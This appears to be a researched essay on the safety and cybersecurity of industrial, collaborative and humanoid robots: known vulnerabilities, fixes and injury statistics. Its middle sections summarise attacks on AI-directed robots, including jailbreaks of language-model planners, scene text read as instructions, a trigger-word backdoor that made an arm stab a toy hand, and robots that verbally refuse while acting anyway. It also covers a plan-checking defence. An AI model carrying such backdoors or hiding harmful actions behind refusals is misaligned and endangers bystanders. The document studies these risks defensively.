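Every component in this example works, including the sensor and the brakes, and the distance on file is the one the engineer calculated. An overloaded network could cause the same delay without an attacker. The remedy is the same in both cases. The sensor timestamps each reading, and the controller stops the arm when the newest reading is older than the calculation allows. The timestamps need as much protection as the readings, because an intruder who can forge them can make old readings look new.

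### Contact

A collision at full speed can exceed the force limits for contact. In the earlier example of a worker's hand, which used invented numbers, the limit was 150 newtons. At 1.0 m/s, the same arm would exert 200 newtons on a free hand and about 450 on a hand lying against a table.

Purely physical protections still help at this point. An intruder working over a network can't make a light arm heavier, remove its padding or move a fence. A hardwired emergency stop also still works, but 0.42 s is too short for a person to find and press it.

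### The factory arm in Milan

Quarta and colleagues studied the physical effects an attack on a robot's software could have. They tested a caged six-axis arm from ABB, one of the largest robot makers, that could carry 6 kg. They found flaws that let them take over the controller remotely, then tried to violate three requirements: the robot must move accurately, not endanger people and not damage itself.

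To reduce the arm's accuracy, the researchers changed a setting that controls how closely a joint follows its planned path, then told the arm to move in a straight line. It strayed from the line by less than 2 mm, which is hard to spot by eye but enough to ruin the part in some jobs.

In the safety test, Quarta and colleagues made the pendant's screen show that the motors were off and the robot was in manual mode, when the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. An operator who trusted the screen might have walked up to an arm that could start at any moment. An injury is less certain, because this arm stood in a cage and the pendant's emergency stop had its own electrical connection to a safety board. That board consisted mostly of relays and simple circuits, and users could not reprogram it. The researchers still doubted that a confused operator would react fast enough to a sudden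 movement.

The researchers did not complete the third test because success would have wrecked the $75,000 robot. Instead, they prepared the harmful settings and showed them to a technician who normally operated the arm, and he confirmed that the settings would be destructive. This is weaker evidence than the measured 2 mm.

Some newer machines had fewer hardwired protections than this arm. On ABB's YuMi cobot, the switch between manual and automatic mode was a button on a screen. Quarta and colleagues had no YuMi to test, but they found evidence in its software that a program could change the mode without the operator.

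### Cobots and home robots

*Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (2017), a broader but shallower study by the security consultancy IOActive from the same year, reported nearly 50 vulnerabilities in home, business and industrial robots. According to TechCentral.ie's *Robots as bad as IoT devices for security vulnerabilities* (2017), Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of IOActive examined apps, operating systems and other software for robots from six companies and found several kinds of weakness in every robot. Some services accepted commands without checking who sent them.

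IOActive did not have all the physical robots and said this did not affect its results. That is reasonable for software flaws, but the lack of physical robots matters more for claims about injuries, which depend on how the arm moves.

In demonstrations published in August 2017, Cerrudo and Apa combined six vulnerabilities in Universal Robots' arms to change the safety settings remotely, after which an arm swung about wildly (Dark Reading, *How to Hack a Robot*). Once a cobot's limits on speed and force are removed, it is much harder to justify letting people stand beside it without a fence. IOActive told Fortune (2017) that even at low speeds the arms' force was "more than sufficient to cause a skull fracture". This was the consultancy's judgement of what the arms could do, and nobody was injured in the demonstration.

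Among the home robots, SoftBank's Pepper and NAO could secretly record sound and video and send them to an outside computer. In IOActive's video, UBTech's Alpha 2, another small humanoid, stabbed a tomato with a screwdriver. UBTech called the video "sensationalistic", New Equipment Digest reported. Spying was probably the more practical worry for most owners.

Cerrudo and Apa argued that anyone who hacks one service on a robot can always disable its software-based protections, because the parts are typically not isolated from each other. This is an overstatement, since some robots do separate them. Their advice to keep safety protections apart from more exposed components is sound, and ABB's relay board is one way to do it.

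### Ransomware on a cobot

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a computer or encrypts its files until the owner pays. In December 2019, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues presented Akerbeltz, which they described as the first known ransomware for industrial robots. Cerrudo and Apa had already demonstrated ransomware on the NAO robot.

The target was a UR3, a small cobot from Universal Robots. Akerbeltz locked the robot, put a message on its pendant, changed the login and encrypted the programs stored in the controller. It also disabled the default safety configuration. The researchers withheld the code and how it worked.

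An attack that locks a robot stops production but doesn't immediately injure anyone. The danger may come later, when somebody has to repair the robot. Most of the American deaths that Layne counted happened during maintenance. After an attack, a technician under pressure to resume production could easily restart a cobot before anyone has checked its safety settings. Akerbeltz did not test this, but injury seems more likely to happen this way than through an intruder aiming the arm at a particular worker.

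All the researchers worked for Alias Robotics, which was developing a product to protect Universal Robots' machines, and they are openly hostile to the manufacturer in the paper. Their demonstration is still specific enough to take seriously. It is unclear whether criminals would find robots worth the trouble. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expected a series of such attacks, but at the time they knew of no malware aimed at robots that had gone beyond a demonstration.

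### What the makers fixed

ABB responded quickly to the flaws that Quarta and colleagues had reported. It confirmed them, patched or mitigated all of them, and warned its customers in 2016, before the paper came out. Some were hard to remove without breaking the way the controller starts up, which is presumably why ABB mitigated them instead of patching them.

The responses of the companies that IOActive contacted varied more. Rethink Robotics issued updates in February 2017 and told New Equipment Digest that it had deliberately left two weaknesses in its research and educational versions. SoftBank said it had patched its robots, according to Engadget (2017), although Apa saw little sign that the vendors overall had fixed much. Universal Robots pointed to its safety certification and had not fixed the flaws by August. Certification was a poor answer because the robot safety standards of the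 time did not explicitly consider attackers.

Two years later, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a UR3 and found several of the old flaws still unfixed, along with more than 300 new ones by their own count. Representatives of Universal Robots told them that the robot "is designed to be open". This openness lets other companies connect grippers, cameras and software, but it also gives an intruder more to exploit.

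Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153*, published in May 2026, describes a vulnerability rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. If a particular remote-command service was on, an intruder on the same network could take control of a cobot without a password. IOActive had exploited a different weakness in the same service nine years earlier. The company responded very differently this time, releasing a fix, thanking Mens for finding the flaw, and telling customers who could not update at once to isolate their robots or switch the service off. Mens warned that an intruder might get from one cobot to a whole fleet.

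Universal Robots' newer control software, PolyScope X, ships with network services switched off, according to its *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*. The company's *Cyber Security Management Certificate*, updated in September 2026, confirms that its parent, Teradyne Robotics, follows an international standard for secure product development. The certificate covers the development process, so it can't guarantee that a particular robot has no flaws. *Universal Robots Embeds New Accessibility Features, Cybersecurity Platforms* (Mattalian, 2026) reported in November that the company was also building security features into its seventh generation of robots.

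None of this automatically protects the robots already in factories, which last for many years. A manager may put off an update because it stops the line or might introduce a new fault, so a robot may run for years without a fix that already exists. *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, a follow-up to the Milan study, describes factory devices that their designers never expected to be connected and that their owners cannot replace quickly.

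### Stopped lines, spoiled parts and stolen programs

Most attacks on a factory robot would cost money without hurting anyone. Quarta and colleagues cite an executive at the robot maker FANUC who said unplanned downtime could cost up to $20,000 a minute in lost profit, and $2 million for a single incident. A criminal who wants a ransom has little reason to injure anyone, because stopping the production line already puts enough pressure on the owner.

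Spoiled products are harder to detect than a stopped line. Nigel Stanley of the testing company TÜV Rheinland explains in Plant Engineering's *Cybersecurity required for safe IIoT robots* that a factory could make many parts before noticing a stealthy attack. The defects can harm people far from the robot. Quarta and colleagues give the example of a slightly altered weld that weakens a car body and endangers the driver.

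Data theft usually causes only a commercial loss or a breach of privacy. A copied program may reveal how a company makes its product, but copying it does not change how the robot moves. However, an intruder who can copy programs may also be able to change the safety settings, so a factory that discovers a theft should check those settings before it lets people back near the robot.

### Has an attack injured anyone?

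No deliberate cyberattack on a workplace robot is publicly known to have injured anyone. In 2017, Cerrudo and Apa told Dark Reading that they had no evidence of any real-world robot hack. When Universal Robots published its May 2026 warning, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting that flaw, though this does not rule out attacks that use other flaws or target other makers' robots.

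Attackers have reached other industrial machinery. Quarta and colleagues mention a 2014 attack that left a German steel mill unable to shut down a blast furnace. In 2015, US authorities received 295 reports of security incidents in industrial control systems, 22 of which reached the core of critical systems. An early survey by Alias Robotics found that 9% of robot users had witnessed a cyberattack, but that figure doesn't show how many of the attacks affected a robot's movements.

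Injury records could miss a case in which a hacked robot hurt someone. The American register of fatal work injuries can't be used to single out deaths involving hacked robots, and an investigator may never ask whether someone had changed a setting on the robot arm that crushed a worker. Companies don't always volunteer information either. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues report that Volkswagen took more than ten days to publicly admit that a robot had killed a worker at one of its German plants in 2015. They also point out that most incidents with traditional factory robots are officially classed as accidents.

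Many of the known robot-related deaths have ordinary explanations, such as someone climbing into a machine that nobody had locked out. Deliberate attacks have probably caused very few injuries so far, if any. But the record covers decades in which most robot arms stood behind fences and many had no outside connection, so it is a poor guide to the risk to people who work beside connected robots without a fence.

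## Are humanoid and AI-directed robots more exposed than factory arms?

Humanoids and robots directed by language models are easier to interfere with than most factory arms, and they usually work without a fence. It is hard to say how much easier, because nearly all the public evidence about humanoids comes from tests of one inexpensive model, and people who sell robot security produced much of it.

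### Radios, legs and language

A factory arm can work for years without an internet connection, but the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, goes online by itself. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, observed that it connected to outside servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnected within seconds whenever the link broke. Owners set up its Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. These links make setup and updates easy, but radio signals pass through fences, so a passer-by may be close enough to connect to the robot.

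The G1's body matters too. The arm that Quarta and colleagues tested had six joints and stood in a cage. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that the G1 has 43 degrees of freedom, or separate ways to move, and can walk to wherever people are.

Some robots also take instructions in ordinary speech. DeGeurin (2026) explains in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that language models make robots easier for untrained people to use. If someone asks for a sliced apple, the model plans the steps: find the apple, put it on the board, find the knife, grab it, and cut. An engineer can test a factory arm's program before anyone switches the arm on, but a language model writes a new plan for each request, so nobody has tested that plan in advance.

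### From the camera to the cloud

For the review *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026, last updated in June) screened 290 papers and analysed 96 on the security and privacy of robots that use foundation models. Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that can handle many tasks. The review divides such a robot into parts, and researchers have interfered with all of them.

Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. Printed patterns have made robots fail at tasks, and false laser signals have made a self-driving car's perception system miss objects. False readings can also affect older robots. Models that read text add a new risk because they may treat words in the scene as instructions, while an ordinary factory camera registers a sign only as a shape.

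Planning, which breaks a request into steps, can fail because of a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to ignore its safety rules. Gong and colleagues cite work in which researchers jailbroke a wheeled Clearpath vehicle and a Unitree robot dog into harmful behaviour. A robot may also refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway, so a test that checks only the replies would wrongly count this as a refusal. Planning can fail even without an attacker if the model doesn't identify a harmless-sounding request as dangerous.

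The movement policy chooses the robot's next action from the plan and the latest sensor readings. In some robots, one model both plans and chooses the actions. Small, plausible changes to the wording of a task can change the robot's movements. A policy can also learn the wrong goal in training. The review's example is a video-game agent trained to fetch a coin from the end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end.

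Execution turns the chosen action into motor commands, and a last check at this stage can catch a dangerous movement. Safety filters adjust a humanoid's movements to prevent collisions. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found, in simulation and on a G1, that these filters can fail when their settings don't suit the task and the surroundings.

The outside infrastructure includes cloud services, software updates and add-ons from other companies. In one study that Gong and colleagues describe, an attacker positioned between a robot vacuum cleaner and its cloud language model could hide obstacles from the model. When robots work as a team, one compromised machine can also mislead the rest.

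Most defences act where the harm appears, which may be far from its source. For example, a monitor that blocks a dangerous movement leaves a corrupted model in place, and that model can produce another. Other defences need access to the model's inner workings, which a robot maker doesn't have if it rents the model over the internet. Gong and colleagues also found no shared benchmark or standard measures, so nobody can combine the success rates in these papers into one estimate of risk.

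### What researchers found in the Unitree G1

After a report of a backdoor in one of its older products, Unitree said in April 2025 that its newer models, including its humanoids, had a more secure version of the software and did not have this flaw, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Researchers soon found other flaws in the newer models.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and two of its robot dogs. They believed the attack could spread from robot to robot, though the example they published only restarted the machine. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that they contacted Unitree in May, heard nothing more after July, and went public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed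 most of the fixes and would send them out soon. According to the official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the flaw affected all four products because all of Unitree's robots use software derived from the same code.

Mayoral-Vilches did the most detailed examination, taking a G1 apart, studying its files and watching its network traffic. The robot protected its configuration files with two layers of encryption, but every unit used the same key for the outer layer. Anyone who extracted that key from one robot could remove the outer layer on all of them. The G1 also sent status reports to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. The reports covered the battery, the temperature of each joint and the running software.

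It is less clear whether sound and pictures left the robot. The summary of the full report says they did, but Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre write in their brief that they could not confirm it. Their ten-minute recording caught status reports of about 4.5 kilobytes each. The brief also gives a traffic rate of about one megabit a second on the same connection, which is thousands of times more than the status reports need, and does not explain the difference. The G1 may have been streaming something else, but these tests don't prove it.

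Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison is somewhat generous, because they credit the G1 with having no secret keys built into its software but describe, in the same brief, keys that every unit shares.

A separate team, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, presented its results at the 2025 congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association. The team could take over any G1 connected to the internet through a flaw in Unitree's cloud service. It also gained full control of a robot by manipulating the AI agent on board. In February 2026, a US government record, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), reported that an outsider could alter Unitree's software updates and the robots would still accept them. The problem appeared to affect every product the company sold at the time.

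Olivier Laflamme spent about three months studying the G1 and published the results in August 2026. Laflamme found two ways to take full control without the owner's login, one of which works from Bluetooth range. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a hijacked G1 could then attack others nearby. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread through a warehouse. Laflamme warned that an intruder could spy through the robot's camera and microphones or switch off its collision detection. Switching off collision detection is more dangerous for bystanders, since a G1 weighs about 40 kilograms.

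Unitree handled this report much better than the one in 2025. It fixed its cloud service between 1 July and 6 August and paid Laflamme $5,000, and Laflamme described the collaboration as close to ideal. A cloud fix protects every robot at once, and this one presumably made the Bluetooth attack much harder. The remaining flaws are in the robot's own software, which each owner has to update. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not verify that any release fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates the severity of the flaw that doesn't depend on Bluetooth at 8.7 out of 10.

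### AI tools that look for flaws

Finding such flaws used to take people who knew both robots and hacking. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, March 2026), which shares its main title with the G1 brief, tested how much of this work an AI tool could do. The researchers gave the tool, CAI, the names of three consumer robots and let it look for weaknesses while a person supervised. It helped them find 38: nine in a Hookii lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk) and 17 in a HOBOT window cleaner.

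The lawnmower's problem was the most widespread because all the mowers used the same login, with which the researchers could reach 267 of them and send them commands. The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth commands without checking who had sent them. The researchers also inferred from its code that an error might reverse a motor, but they did not confirm this in a working test. They controlled the window cleaner's motors and concluded that an intruder could switch off its suction while it clung to a window, though they don't report making one fall.

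The three assessments took about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The tool was nearly five times as fast, but the saving was much smaller than the "months" of specialist research mentioned in the paper's summary. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the times are approximate, not controlled measurements. An outside team that examined the exoskeleton without the tool got similar results in about five hours.

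The study also argues that AI lets people without specialist knowledge hack robots. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because robot-security specialists ran the tool. A proper test would give the tool to beginners and count what they found.

Tools that make flaws easier to find can also help manufacturers, if they want the results. A lawnmower company could use one to find a shared login before it sells any machines. But engineers still have to fix the flaw and test the fix, and then somebody has to install the update. Hypershell told the researchers that it "is not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". The researchers decided not to request entries in the public CVE catalogue of flaws, which they consider ineffective, so owners and other researchers will find it harder to look up their findings. The researchers also assigned the severity ratings themselves.

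Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and employs several of the researchers, benefits if customers believe that AI has made robots easier to attack. The basic weaknesses in the study are still believable, because a device that accepts commands from anyone is insecure regardless of who reports it.

### Hidden triggers in planning models

A planning model can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular word appears. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted such backdoors by altering only the small add-on that adapts the main language model to household tasks. An attacker would need to supply the add-on's training data or have access to its training, and would later have to get the trigger word into a request.

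The researchers tested seven language models with two triggers each. The models produced the full harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time when a trigger was present. They behaved normally in at least 99.4% of cases without one, so an owner who tried out the robot on everyday requests would probably notice nothing. When one model had 20 triggers, the least reliable trigger worked 98.1% of the time, and other words set off the harmful behaviour in only 1.6% of cases.

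The tampering did not show in ordinary performance either. The researchers ran plans for six simple tasks, such as reading a book or turning on a light, in a simulated home. Across five of the models, average success ranged from 37% to 69% before the tampering and from 45% to 71% after it. The planners often failed even before the tampering, and the largest of the seven models was small by current standards. Larger models may be harder to corrupt, but the study doesn't show that.

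In a demonstration with a real robot arm, Al Nahian and colleagues asked for an apple and included a trigger word in the request. The arm put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and used it on a toy hand. The arm was a UR5e, a cobot from Universal Robots. If the knife had been real, the cobot's limits on speed and force might not have prevented an injury.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

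The same group designed a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), in which a second language model reads the plan and stops the robot if a step looks harmful. Some plans are hard to judge because each step seems harmless on its own. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several other chores, put the cup on a table and later serve coffee in it. PROTEA therefore ignores objects that don't matter to the plan, checks one step at a time and records what has happened to each remaining object.

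To test it, the researchers inserted harmful behaviour into 750 harmless household plans, sometimes scattering it among many ordinary steps. They measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged. They also tried a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once.

| Model acting as judge | Whole plan at once: precision / recall | PROTEA, step by step: precision / recall |
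|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% / 94% | 81% / 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% / 86% | 75% / 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% / 96% | 69% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% / 79% | Recall improved |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91% / 53% | Recall improved |
| Phi-4 | 90% / 51% | Recall improved |

The step-by-step method helped the three models that had missed harmful plans most often. It made the other three worse because they began to flag ordinary actions as harmful, such as walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. Nearly a third of Grok-3-mini's alarms were false. Altaweel and colleagues recommend choosing the method to suit the model. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all six and might do better.

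False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where harmful plans are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 plans are harmful, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Only about one alarm in 54 is real, and an owner may well switch the judge off after so many false ones.

All the models performed worst on the loss of important items, such as keys, wallets and phones. This makes sense, since throwing something away is harmful only if somebody wanted to keep it. In the group's demonstration, a real robot carried out a harmful plan by dropping a medicine container in the bin. This showed that a robot could execute such a plan, but didn't measure how often PROTEA would stop one.

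PROTEA also depends on a judge that nobody has tampered with and on accurate information about the room. If a camera misidentifies bleach as water, the judge will approve the drink. The defence may well catch the attack on the toy hand, but the published tests don't establish that it would. They don't include plans from the group's own corrupted planners, and none of the six kinds of harm they cover involves cutting a person.

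### How the risk compares with a factory arm

A large factory arm can hit much harder than a G1, but an intruder who takes over a fenced arm can hurt only people inside the fence or within reach of a thrown part. Someone who takes over a humanoid can walk it up to a person. A humanoid is also harder to stop, because it may fall when it loses power. Cobots are somewhere in between, since they work beside people but are bolted in place.

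A single flaw can also reach more machines when a company sells many identical robots that all report to the same servers. One shared login gave access to 267 lawnmowers, while Quarta and colleagues found 28 factory robots on the open internet, though the two figures measure different things. Factories can have this problem too if they connect a whole fleet of cobots to one network.

There is strong evidence that the G1 itself has security flaws. Several researchers found flaws in it, official records describe some of them, and Unitree fixed one and paid for the report of it. But the researchers are less independent of each other than they seem. Makris and Finisterre wrote their brief with Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, and the March 2026 study lists Laflamme as an outside collaborator of Alias. The team that spoke at the CCC congress provides a useful check on their findings.

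Generalising from the G1 to other humanoids is much harder. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. A more expensive humanoid may be better protected, or fewer people may have looked for its flaws.

Laboratory takeovers also don't show how often people will get hurt. In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches quoted an earlier review that reported no known major public cyberattack on a humanoid. At that time companies had only small numbers of humanoids in carefully controlled trials, so attackers had few targets and few bystanders were within reach. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth until makers fix the known flaws. That would give a humanoid some of the separation that factory arms once had by default, but the robot would lose the cloud services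 that some of its functions need.

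## Can an insecure robot be safe?

An insecure robot can be safe if an intruder can't tamper with what protects people from it, such as a fence or a weak motor. If its protections depend on software that an intruder could change, the robot may never hurt anyone, but the people who work near it have no good reason to count on that. Security measures can also make a robot more dangerous, for example by requiring a worker to enter a password before using the stop button.

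### The argument

The case against insecure robots has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A robot protects its co-workers only if its protections hold whenever people are within its reach.
2. Outsiders can alter the protections of an insecure robot.
3. Therefore nobody can rely on an insecure robot to protect its co-workers.

Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues go further and call a security-first approach a "sine qua non" (an indispensable condition) of safe operation, partly because of how manufacturers build robots. Most robots have an outer network for the operator and an inner one that links the sensors, motors and controller. The outer network typically has some encryption and identity checks, but the inner one often has none, so anyone who can physically reach it could disrupt the robot completely.

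Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues worked for a company that sells robot security, but university researchers have reached a similar view. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, call security a prerequisite for assuring that a cobot is safe, because cobots rely on more sensors and fail in more complicated ways than older arms. Assuring safety here means showing that the risk is acceptable, which is a more modest aim than being safe. BSI's *Safety of machinery security aspects related to functional safety* is more cautious and says only that security threats "can lead to" a machine losing its ability to operate safely.

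### How often must a protection hold?

Taken literally, the first premise means that no robot is safe, because brakes and sensors sometimes fail. Performance level d, which most industrial robots need, allows a robot that runs day and night up to about a 0.9% chance per year of losing a safety function to a fault. A fairer premise would require protections to work often enough to keep the risk tolerable.

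Insecurity then matters if it adds noticeably to that 0.9%. If a safety manager estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody will tamper with a robot's protections, tampering adds only about a ninth to the risk from faults. At 1 in 20, tampering is nearly six times as likely as a fault. Tampering can also remove several protections at once, even on a robot with two separate safety channels.

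Nobody can give the real figure, and it may jump overnight when somebody publishes a flaw. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that factories are rarely equipped to work out quickly how a new security flaw affects safety. A cobot's safety certification may be correct in spring and wrong by autumn, even if nobody has touched the machine.

### Protections that an intruder can't change

The second premise is too broad, because "insecure" covers weaknesses that have nothing to do with injuries. For example, a robot that leaks its camera images is insecure, but someone who can only view those images can't raise the robot's speed limit.

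Some protections, such as fences and lightweight parts, also still work if an attacker completely takes over the controller. Gleirscher and colleagues call them intrinsic because they need no control equipment.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a hand lying against a table could take a blow from the arm at up to 0.34 m/s. Suppose the arm's gearing keeps it below 0.25 m/s and its motors can't push harder than 150 newtons, the limit for that hand. A blow would then be at most about 112 newtons, whatever commands an intruder sent. Such an arm could be safe to touch even with a weak password, though it would be too slow for many jobs.

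That applies to a bare arm, but Gleirscher and colleagues note that the tool, the workpiece or the process is often more dangerous than the cobot itself. They analyse a cell in which a cobot passes parts between an operator and a spot-welding machine. If somebody walks into the cell, the welding machine must switch off and the cobot must start adjusting its speed to the person's distance. Both reactions depend on the control system. A weak arm doesn't protect people from the welding sparks, but a solid screen would.

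Hardwired protections, such as the relay board on the ABB arm in Milan, rely on circuits rather than on software that a user can rewrite. They can stop an intruder who has only a network connection, but they are less effective against someone who can open the cabinet. *Impact of security on safety*, a guide for cobot users by Karachristou and Clark, calls current employees the hardest attackers to guard against, because they have physical access and know the system well.

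Gleirscher and colleagues also describe an official attempt to connect the two kinds of analysis, a technical report called IEC TR 63069. It advises engineers to set up a security perimeter and analyse safety inside it. This makes the safety analysis manageable because engineers don't have to consider an intruder at every step, but the result depends on the perimeter being secure. If someone gets through and changes the robot's settings, the calculations may still be correct for the old settings, but they no longer describe the robot.

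### Luck and good grounds

"Cannot be relied on" is also a weaker claim than "cannot protect". A cobot could keep its factory-default password for ten years, stop every time someone came too close, and be scrapped without having hurt anyone. It would have protected the people working near it, even though the factory had no good reason to expect that it would.

A manager deciding whether to take down the fence around a robot needs good reason beforehand to believe the robot will be safe without it. Ten years without an accident at another plant are poor evidence if nobody there ever tried to break into the robot's systems.

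Security isn't enough to make a robot safe either. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues report that Robert Williams's family won $10 million from the manufacturer of the system that killed him, after a jury found that it had not been designed carefully enough. In 2016 a robot crushed Regina Allen Elsea, aged 20, at a car-parts plant in Alabama, and the US safety regulator announced 23 safety violations there. Better security would not have prevented either death. The same paper cites a study that linked surgical robots to at least 144 deaths and more than 1,000 injuries between 2000 and 2013. The problems it lists include uncontrolled movements, sparks and lost video, but not security breaches.

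These cases count against making security the first priority, although they do not refute the claim that security is necessary, since a necessary condition need not be sufficient. A factory that has neither a lockout procedure nor a protected network should probably start with lockout, because people have died when it was missing and no publicly known cyberattack on a workplace robot has injured anyone.

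A robot's safety depends on its security only to the extent that its protections rely on things an intruder could change. That dependence is small for a slow, padded arm with a harmless gripper and very large for a humanoid that needs software to stay upright.

### Can an unsafe robot protect anyone?

An unsafe robot can still protect people, if protecting them includes doing dangerous work in their place. A robot that sprays car bodies keeps painters away from the fumes, even if it breaks a technician's arm one day. Determining whether it prevents more harm than it causes requires injury statistics.

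In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) estimated the balance for the United States. They used injury rates from about 80,000 workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011, mainly larger ones in hazardous industries. They lacked local counts of robots, so they estimated each area's exposure from the national number of robots in each industry and the area's mix of industries in 1990. Local conditions might affect both robot purchases and injuries, so they also used the spread of robots in nine European countries to isolate the growth in robot use that came from better technology.

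An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16% of the average. In manufacturing, the drop was 1.75 injuries, or 28%. Because these are rates per worker, the drop does not simply reflect robots reducing the number of workers. Areas that gained more robots after 2005 had not been getting safer faster than other areas in the late 1990s, which makes a cause other than robots less likely.

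Injuries that kept people off work, the most serious in the data, did not change significantly, though employers may have reported them less reliably. Gihleb and colleagues estimated the savings at roughly $1.7 billion a year. This is probably too high because they applied the result to everyone who worked in 2011, even though their sample came from hazardous industries and only manufacturing showed a clear effect.

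Research on Amazon's warehouses found almost the opposite pattern. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) examined injury records from 2016 to 2020 at 141 of the company's fulfilment centres. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones, and the others were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems.

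The effect on total injuries depends on the initial ratio of severe to non-severe injuries. Suppose a conventional warehouse has five of each a year per 100 workers. With the same percentage changes, it would have three severe and nearly nine non-severe injuries, so the total would rise from 10 to almost 12. The total would fall only if severe injuries had initially been almost twice as common as non-severe ones.

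The difference between factories and warehouses probably comes from which tasks the robots take over. A factory robot may do the lifting or welding itself. Amazon's mobile robots bring shelves to a worker, who no longer walks for miles but still picks every item by hand. In online posts that the researchers analysed, some workers at robotic sites described the job as "not physically exhausting" but reported targets two to three times as high as elsewhere. Non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as the winter holidays, and Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase to the faster pace.

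A robot can cause such an injury without touching anyone. Fences, force limits and passwords won't prevent a strained wrist, but lower targets and more varied tasks might.

Other figures for Amazon are mixed. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's count of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54% more than at the others. GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon’s warehouses more efficient* cites Amazon's own figures for 2022, when robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries than the others and 18% fewer injuries that led to lost working time.

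Different definitions explain some of this. The Senate HELP Committee, which oversees US labour policy, counted injuries as serious if they led to lost time or modified duty, which includes many sprains that Burtch and colleagues would call non-severe. Definitions can't explain Amazon's lower total, but that figure comes from a later year and from the company with the most at stake. The 77% figure still draws attention. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reported in October that Amazon's robots faced renewed scrutiny after the study, although the study's data end in 2020.

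*Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 33 US states to estimate that robots prevented about 33,000 nonfatal injuries a year between 1996 and 2010 but added 42 deaths. In monetary terms, the deaths offset between 14% and 27% of the benefit.

Robots can hardly have killed 42 extra people a year directly, because Layne found only 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. Layne's word search may have missed some, but surely not hundreds. If the increase is real, robots must have caused most of it indirectly, perhaps by leaving people the more dangerous jobs. Ang and colleagues take a rise in deaths involving tools and equipment as a sign of the robots' influence, but that category includes ladders and hand tools, so the rise is weak evidence.

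European figures show no such rise. *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) associates a 10% increase in robots with 1.96% fewer injuries and 0.066% fewer deaths. The benefit appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong worker protection, so buying robots doesn't make a workplace safer by itself. VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians* reports that injuries in China fell almost entirely because existing occupations became safer, rather than because people lost their jobs.

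Fewer injuries don't necessarily mean better health. Gihleb and colleagues found that the same increase in robots was associated with 10.5% more deaths from drugs and alcohol in the United States, which they attributed to pressure and fear in the job market. They found no significant effect on mental health in Germany, where robots had not caused widespread job losses. The Rockwool Foundation's *Industrial robots cause fewer occupational injuries, but more stress in the workplace* (2024) reports a similar trade-off in Denmark.

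Industrial robots seem to have prevented many more injuries than they caused, so an unsafe robot can protect people. But it may not protect the same people it endangers. For example, a welding robot spares the welder it replaces from burns but creates a new risk for the technician who clears its jams. The overall benefit also does not excuse a missing guard, because the factory could have installed the robot with one.

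### Who may press the stop button?

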